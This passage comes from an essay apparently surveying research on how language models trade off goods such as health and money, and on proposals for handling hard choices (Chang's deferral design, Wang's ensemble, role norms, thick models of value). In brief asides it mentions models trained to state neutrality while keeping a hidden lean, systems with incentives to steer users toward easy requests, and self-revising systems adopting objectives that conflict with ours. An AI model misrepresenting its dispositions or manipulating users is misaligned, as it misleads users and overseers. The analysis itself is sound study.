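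Forced choice produced the ranking in this test, but a model with no lean would have split its forced answers evenly. The exchange rates may describe how GPT-4o breaks ties when it must choose. That matters for a system that must send one ambulance to one of two places, but much less for one that can treat two people alike or refer the decision to someone else. The model's neutral answer doesn't prove it has no lean, because developers may have trained it to call all lives equal without removing the lean.

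An answer of "No preference" doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap. The small-improvement test could distinguish the two. If a model is indifferent between saving ten lives in one country and ten in another, adding an eleventh life to either side should settle the choice, whereas with a gap it might not. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear favorite, it often picked "A" regardless of which outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". They treat this as indifference and average over the two orders, which gives 50%. This improved their fit to the models' other choices, but a preferential gap would also produce 50%.

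Even varying the quantities gradually doesn't reveal gaps in a model's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) looks for the point on a path between a better and a worse option at which the model is equally likely to choose either, and treats that point as indifference. A probability that changes smoothly from below 50% to above it must cross 50% somewhere. A model could therefore appear to trade two goods at an exact rate even if, like Ana, it had no preference across a wide range.

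The clinical results suggest that models can pick an option without being explicitly told to. When Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options, although the prompt presented only those two and the cases were written to make deferral difficult. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that models also tend to commit to an answer without such pressure when the stated preferences leave a question unanswered.

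How a model trades one good for another can also depend on whether it answers with a rating or a paragraph. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked eleven models about governments that restrict a right for the sake of something else, such as public safety. On a set of 20 scenarios, no model's ratings on a five-point scale differed significantly from those of four human annotators. When the models wrote a paragraph instead, nine of the eleven did, and most of those endorsed restrictions more readily than the annotators. An evaluation that uses only ratings could miss a tradeoff that shows up when the model gives advice.

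Newer measurements still use forced choices. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* makes models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose between pairs of people, companies or countries. Its rankings exclude the pairs on which a model refused to choose. The dashboard also doesn't vary quantities, so its scores can't serve as exchange rates.

### What a repeated answer shows

A model that recommends the same treatment ten times out of ten could have a settled tradeoff between autonomy and harm, or it could be falling back on a default in hard cases, like an investor who has no view about which assets are better and always buys equal amounts of each.

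Changing the values at stake in a case can show whether a model's recommendation depends on them. When Chandak and colleagues only reworded the value-laden sentences in their cases, three leading models changed their recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when nothing changed. When the researchers reversed the ethical content of those sentences, the models changed their recommendation 23% of the time. The recommendations therefore depend partly on the values at stake and not just on the wording. Still, about three-quarters of them stayed the same after the reversal. Other facts in the cases may have justified them, or the models may have been following a general rule such as "treat if in doubt".

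A model can also answer each case consistently while weighting the goods differently from case to case. If it put autonomy first in psychiatry and avoiding harm first in pediatrics, it would repeat every answer perfectly, but the fitted weights would be an average that describes neither field. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure how priorities change with context. The mixture of orderings poses a different problem, because a model that switched between orderings at random would give different answers to the same case whenever the orderings disagreed. The clinical models rarely did that, which suggests they either had one ordering or switched according to the case. They were also mostly larger than the models Chawla and colleagues tested, which may explain the different results.

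### Whether training transmitted human preferences

The best evidence that models pick up human tradeoffs comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026). Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the US population, to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and much else. GPT-5.4 answered the same questions before anyone had published the human results, so it couldn't have copied them.

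GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. This is partly because the model's answers were less noisy. People who saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for noise, the researchers estimate that the model matched the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, though with a wide margin of error.

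Agreement about which life is better doesn't guarantee agreement about rates. Compared with people, and measured against income, GPT-5.4 gave these weights to a longer life and to hardship at work:

| | Direct answers | Answers after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | about 45% more | about 127% more |
| Hardship at work | about 31% less | about 75% more |

The model's direct answers are statistically compatible with human exchange rates, but also with substantially different ones. With reasoning, the model predicted people's choices better, but its exchange rates were less accurate. For longevity, the difference from the human rate was too large to attribute to chance. A designer who checked only how often the model agreed with people would have picked the reasoning version, despite its less accurate rates.

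The study also prompted GPT-5.4 to choose as a person would, which tests whether it can predict people's choices. It doesn't test whether the model would apply people's rates when acting as an assistant. The model did not recover individual preferences either, since giving it people's age, family situation and answers to questions about their attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions. Because both the people and the model had to pick a life, the match can't show whether the model has gaps in its preferences where people do.

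It is hard to tell how faithfully a model has picked up human preferences without human answers to the same questions. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. All three favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, and about 92.5% of choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The models may have inherited this lean from the people who wrote or rated their training data, or training may have exaggerated it.

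Even a close match between a model's rates and human rates wouldn't show which stage of training produced it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have utilities more similar to one another, and they suspect the cause is overlapping text from the first stage of training, before anyone labels answers. To trace a rate to labelers, researchers would need to measure the labelers' own tradeoffs, train a model on their choices, and compare its tradeoffs before and after.

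Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger Llama model simulated the citizens from profiles based on census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not seen in training. Training can therefore move a model's choices toward a chosen group's, but the preferences in this case were one model's guesses about what people want.

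## Proposals for choices that preferences leave open

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to choose between her two job offers. One pays $50,000 a year and would leave her with a healthy back, while the other pays $70,000 and would leave her with back pain. She has no preference between them, so even an assistant that has learned her preferences perfectly can't use them to decide. It could return the choice to her, pick a job at random, or follow some standard other than her preferences. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed versions of each. The proposals differ in who chooses and how openly, and none of them finds a correct rate for trading health against money.

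### Returning the choice to a person

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that people face hard choices all the time, so machines that share our values and choose for us should face them too. Chang holds that the options in a hard choice are on a par, and that a machine shouldn't settle such a choice by chance. When options are on a par, Chang thinks the way they relate to each other always rules out flipping a coin, although a shortage of time might still justify it. The way they relate doesn't rule it out when we can't compare the options or don't know enough about them.

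This goes too far for small decisions. Wang sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but thinks a coin toss often seems unfitting for a choice as serious as that of Sartre's student. The case against chance is also strong when an agency places a child in foster care.

Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, describes how a hiring system could work instead:

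1. The system rates applicants on criteria such as productivity and teamwork, using the judgments of people who know them.
2. Two applicants come out on top. Arun is highly productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues.
3. The system reports a hard choice to the hiring committee instead of ranking the two.
4. After discussion, the committee may commit to productivity, which means resolving to stand behind it as something the firm especially values.
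5. The system raises the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead, leaves its earlier rankings alone, and uses the new weight from then on.

The committee can also "drift", choosing Arun for good reasons without giving productivity more importance. The system then records the choice but still treats the pair as a hard case.

Chang holds that a commitment creates a new reason, so the committee must actually make the commitment, even if the system could predict it perfectly. If the system changed the weight without a real commitment, it would rank later applicants by a priority that the committee doesn't hold. Someone who doubts that commitments create reasons can still agree that predicting a choice doesn't replace making it. If an assistant correctly predicted that Ana would choose job H and accepted the job for her, she could still object that the choice was hers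 to make.

The design also changes how to treat disagreement between human decision-makers. Two courts might place the same child in different homes. Chang argues that some of this variation, which an analyst may dismiss as noise, may come from choices with more than one good answer. An AI system that learned from the average of such decisions would be correcting for differences that were not errors.

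Chang admits that asking people will make some systems too slow to be useful, and concludes that AI is less suitable for fields with many hard choices. The design is also at an early stage. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models and includes work on recruitment and an app to guide people through personal choices.

### Detecting a hard choice

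A system must recognize hard choices before it can return them. Wang calls optimizing systems' failure to recognize them the Identification Problem. A model giving each option a probability of about 50% isn't enough to show that a choice is hard, because ignorance or an exact tie can produce the same figure. Developers could instead train a language model on choices that people have labeled as hard. Wang doubts that this would work in practice, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and a small panel of experts wouldn't represent the public.

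Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models, each with its own permissible weights on the goods. The proposal builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's model of permissible weightings. The system ranks one option above another if every reward model scores it higher, and treats the choice as hard if the models' rankings differ.

Ana values a healthy back at $10,000 to $40,000 a year, so a simple ensemble has one model that uses the low figure and one that uses the high figure. Job H pays $50,000, and adding the value of a healthy back makes it worth $60,000 to her in the first model and $90,000 in the second.

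| Pay in job M | Choice at $10,000 | Choice at $40,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | H | H | H preferred |
| $70,000 | M | H | hard choice |
| $70,500 | M | H | hard choice |
| $95,000 | M | M | M preferred |

An extra $500 doesn't settle the matter, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test, which no single weighted sum can do.

Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimization, which engineers use when they assume that correct weights exist but don't know them. The ensemble assumes that there are no correct weights. However, the models can disagree in the same way in both cases. Suppose Ana did have an exact price for a healthy back, and the designers had two poor estimates of it, $10,000 and $40,000. Their models would disagree about the same jobs, but the designers should then ask her more questions instead of telling her that her choice is hard. The ensemble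 therefore works only if its designers already know that the spread in the weights reflects what is permissible. Somebody also has to set the limits of that spread. Wang offers the idea as a conceptual exploration, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### Picking an option without resolving the choice

Wang also argues that a system that recognizes a hard choice still can't resolve it, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice means forming a preference through deliberation where there was none before. If Sartre's student had thought hard and come to prefer joining the fight, he would have changed what he cared about and become a somewhat different person. A coin flip could also have sent him to the fight, but it wouldn't have changed him in this way.

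A system can easily pick an option by randomizing or by dropping all but one of the models in its ensemble. But to resolve the choice, it would have to revise its own objectives as people do, and Wang knows of no technology that allows this. Some systems modify their own reward models, but they follow learning rules that people designed for human purposes. Wang takes this limit as a fact about current AI and does not try to prove it.

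The argument relies on a demanding definition of resolution. By looser standards, a system that reasoned for an hour and then consistently favored job H would have formed a preference. But even if a system could resolve a choice in the full sense, that would do little for Ana. An assistant that came to care more about health would have changed its own objectives, and Ana would still have no preference between the jobs.

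Returning every hard choice to humans isn't practical either. Wang points out that a self-driving car could face many of them on one trip, and that handing each to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and be seriously dangerous. The same is probably true in algorithmic trading, health care and war, so Wang thinks it makes more sense to focus on decisions that are neither frequent nor urgent.

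In urgent cases, choosing at random is fast, easy and perhaps fair, but it seems wrong when lives depend on the result. Wang regards cases where neither asking a person nor choosing at random is suitable as a reason to consider systems that can resolve hard choices themselves, but reaches no verdict on them. Objections include that such systems might adopt objectives that conflict with ours, that their decisions would be harder to explain, and that people may be entitled to make some tradeoffs themselves.

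It is often better to ask people to choose a rule than to ask them to decide each case. The liver researchers left policymakers to choose an allocation policy in advance, so doctors did not have to debate the value of fairness each time a liver became available. Engineers could likewise ask the public how much risk a car may impose on cyclists to save its passengers time, long before any car has to act on the answer.

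### Objectives with more than one number

Designers can also give a system a vector-valued objective, which leaves some options unranked because it keeps a separate score for each good instead of adding the scores up. Suppose job H scores 1 for health and 50 for pay (in thousands of dollars), and job M scores 0 for health and 70 for pay. A third job, K, causes mild pain and pays $60,000, so it scores 0.5 for health and 60 for pay.

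The system then needs a choice function, a rule that takes a list of options and returns the acceptable ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes two. The first keeps an option unless another beats it on every score, so all three jobs stay. The second keeps an option only if it comes first on at least one score, so it removes K, even though a middling job might be what Ana wants.

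A small ensemble has a similar flaw. Suppose job K paid $62,000 and caused mild pain, which for Ana is half as bad as the pain in job M. K would be her best job if a healthy back were worth $20,000 to her, but neither the model that values it at $10,000 nor the one that values it at $40,000 would rank K first. An ensemble for more than two options therefore needs models inside the permissible range as well as at its ends.

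A system can learn a vector-valued objective if people are allowed to keep more than one option. In a simulated example in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a person has two hidden utilities and keeps both options when each is better on a different utility. A statistical model recovered both utilities from 100 such choices, up to a change of scale. The model could therefore learn how the person ranks options on each good, but not how much of one good is worth a given amount of the other.

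Someone might also keep both options because the difference in value between them is too small to notice. The paper models such a person with a single utility and a margin within which differences go unnoticed. The full small-improvement test can distinguish this case from Ana's. A person who doesn't notice $500 won't prefer M+ to M, whereas Ana does prefer M+ to M and still can't rank M+ against H.

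Letting people keep both options also matters for Chang's design. The paper studies a system that can act, do nothing or defer to a person. The system has less reason to defer if the person seems irrational, and people can seem irrational when they are forced to choose between options they can't compare. Training on forced answers could therefore weaken a system's reasons to return to people the choices that preferences leave open.

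Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend incomplete preferences partly because they represent what people want more accurately. A system with a complete ranking of careers might steer people toward the top-ranked ones before they had formed a preference. Incompleteness might also make a system less manipulative. A system that earns reward for satisfying whatever its user currently asks for has an incentive to encourage requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving a system complete preferences within each context and none between contexts, so that it has no incentive to move people from one to another. They say it is still unclear how to build such a system at scale.

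A common worry is that a system with incomplete preferences could make a series of trades that ends in a loss. An assistant with no preference between M+ and H might swap M+ for H and later swap H for M, leaving Ana with the same painful job and $500 less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a solution from recent philosophical work, which is never to accept an option worse than one already turned down. The assistant would then refuse M because it had given up M+. This rule prevents the loss but doesn't settle whether the assistant should choose M+ or H.

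### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and replace preferences as the target. They want each AI system to follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They argue that much of today's preference training already works this way. A labeler who picks the more helpful of two answers is usually judging how well each meets a standard of helpfulness, rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

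For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. When Ana asks about her jobs, a good assistant helps her understand what each would be like, respects her decision, and takes no position on which is better. This standard gives definite guidance on how to behave in a hard choice without ranking the options. It is also easier to agree on, because people could accept it without agreeing on how much health is worth.

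Norms can also settle some conflicts between people. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes stories using copyrighted material. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a norm could let copyright holders veto this use, however many users favor it. Nobody would then have to weigh the users' enjoyment against the copyright holders' losses.

Wang replies that role norms produce hard choices too. A good assistant should be thorough and should also respect Ana's time, and neither norm specifies how much of one to give up for the other. Wang adds that the alternatives to preference data tend to rely on experts, which makes them less democratic. Negotiation would help with that objection if ordinary people really took part. It would help with conflicts between norms only if the parties also agreed on when each norm takes priority.

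### Richer models of what people value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that systems record people's values in "thick models of value", which also represent the reasons for those values and the connections between them. A preference ordering contains none of this, and an instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't define what helpfulness involves. Like a grammar, a thick model limits what can count as a value but leaves people free to decide which values to hold.

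One approach that Edelman and colleagues describe excludes aims that merely serve some further end, such as acquiring wealth. An assistant using this approach would ask Ana what she wants the extra $20,000 for. If she wants it for her son's education, and wants a healthy back so that she can lift him, then both goods matter to her as ways of caring for him. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a more comprehensive value can show when each of two conflicting values should take priority, as respect for the listener may do for honesty and tact. Ana might decide that her son needs her strength now and the money later, and take job H. But she might also find the choice just as hard after considering it in terms of caring for him.

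Their main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which has two steps:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer. Someone who starts with a Bible verse may end up hoping that the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience.
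2. Participants judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one of these values to another in that situation. An algorithm combines their judgments into a graph and finds the values that people consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people with opposing views can accept the procedure, but it doesn't show how much of one value is worth giving up for another, because the graph only orders values within a situation. People can also disagree about which value is wiser, so the algorithm still has to aggregate their judgments.

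Edelman and colleagues object that laundering preferences brings in outside judgments about what counts as full information or addiction. Thick models also bring in such judgments, for example about which aims are merely instrumental, but make those judgments easier to inspect. The paper describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### The rate implied by every action

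All of these proposals face the objection that a system can't act without trading one good for another. If it spends money on a patient's health, it has treated the improvement as worth the money, whether or not anyone wrote down an exchange rate. Waiting for a person to decide is also a choice, because the patient stays ill in the meantime. After enough decisions, an analyst could fit weights to the system's record, as researchers have done with chatbots, so refusing to set a rate may only hide the one the system uses.

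Hiding it can also be wasteful. Suppose an assistant buys Ana a year without back pain for $30,000, then turns down the same relief for $15,000 the next year. Both decisions fall within her range, so each is permissible on its own. But if the assistant had declined the expensive year and bought the cheap one, she would have had the same amount of relief and $15,000 more. Using a single rate consistently would have prevented this.

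The objection is right that no system can avoid making tradeoffs, but this doesn't show that any particular rate is correct. A single choice only puts a limit on the rate. If Ana takes job H over job M at $70,000, she acts as if a healthy back were worth at least $20,000, which could mean $21,000 or $40,000. The argument from waste supports using a consistent rate but not a specific one, because the assistant could have avoided the loss by using either $20,000 or $35,000 throughout.

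Choosing a permissible rate is therefore different from discovering a correct one. An analyst who reports $25,000 as Ana's price has made it up, but an assistant can adopt $25,000 as a working rule, with her permission, without misreporting anything. She can later change the rule to $35,000 without implying that the first figure was wrong, and neither figure is evidence of what her health is worth.

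The objection does succeed against a system that claims to be neutral. Its designers should find out what rate it uses in practice and publish that rate, especially if the system serves many people. An assistant that applied a rate of $25,000 to a million people with Ana's preferences and offers would send all of them to job H. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares this kind of influence to that of well-meaning parents. Each of their choices may be reasonable, but a child who follows all of them ends up living the life the parents wanted. When there is time, the system can avoid this by asking each person.

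### The clinic and the rebate under each proposal

Public choices are harder to return, because no one person can settle them. In the town that must choose between a clinic and a tax rebate, Rosa's score is 0.6 higher with the clinic, while Sam's and Tess's are each 0.2 lower. Suppose the town council gives Sam and Tess a weight of 1 each and considers any weight from 0.5 to 1.5 permissible for Rosa. The clinic has the higher total if Rosa's weight is more than two-thirds.

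| Proposal | Result | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's ensemble | Hard choice: the rebate wins by 0.1 at a weight of 0.5, and the clinic by 0.5 at 1.5 | Which weights are permissible |
| Chang's design | The council chooses, by commitment or by drift | Who may commit the town |
| A separate score for each resident | Both projects remain acceptable | Which one to build |
| Role norms | The clinic if basic care comes first, the rebate if the majority rules | Which norm takes priority |
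| Thick models of value | Residents' reasons, and perhaps a better project | How much each reason counts |
| A published working rate, such as equal weights | The clinic, by 0.2 | Whether to keep the rate |

The ensemble's answer depends heavily on the permissible range. If the council decided that nobody may count for less than anybody else, Rosa's weight would have to be 1, every model would favor the clinic, and the choice would no longer be hard. Every model would also favor the clinic if Rosa could count for more than the others but not for less. Much of the dispute would then be about the range, which the council has to settle before it can run the ensemble.

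Commitment is also less convincing here than in Ana's case. Ana gives up her own money when she commits to her health, but if the council commits to its poorest residents, Sam and Tess lose out, and they may not share the commitment. If the council is divided, it will have to vote, which brings back the problems of aggregation.

A commitment can also settle later choices that the council has never discussed. To choose the clinic, the system would raise the lowest permissible weight on Rosa to just above two-thirds. Suppose the next proposal is a bus line that would raise Rosa's score by 0.5 and lower Sam's and Tess's by 0.15 each. The bus line needs a weight on Rosa of only 0.6, so the system would approve it without asking the council. If the bus line had come first, committing to it would have raised the minimum only to just above 0.6, and the clinic would still have gone to the council.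 Chang welcomes this dependence on order as a reflection of how values develop. But it gives whoever sets the agenda some control over which decisions the council makes, much as the order of rounds decided the vote between health, income and leisure.

Before returning the choice to the council, a system should look for an option that makes the decision easier. All three residents would prefer the rebate to the clinic if Sam and Tess compensated Rosa enough, so every model in the ensemble would rank the rebate with compensation above the clinic. The council would still have to decide how large the payment should be.
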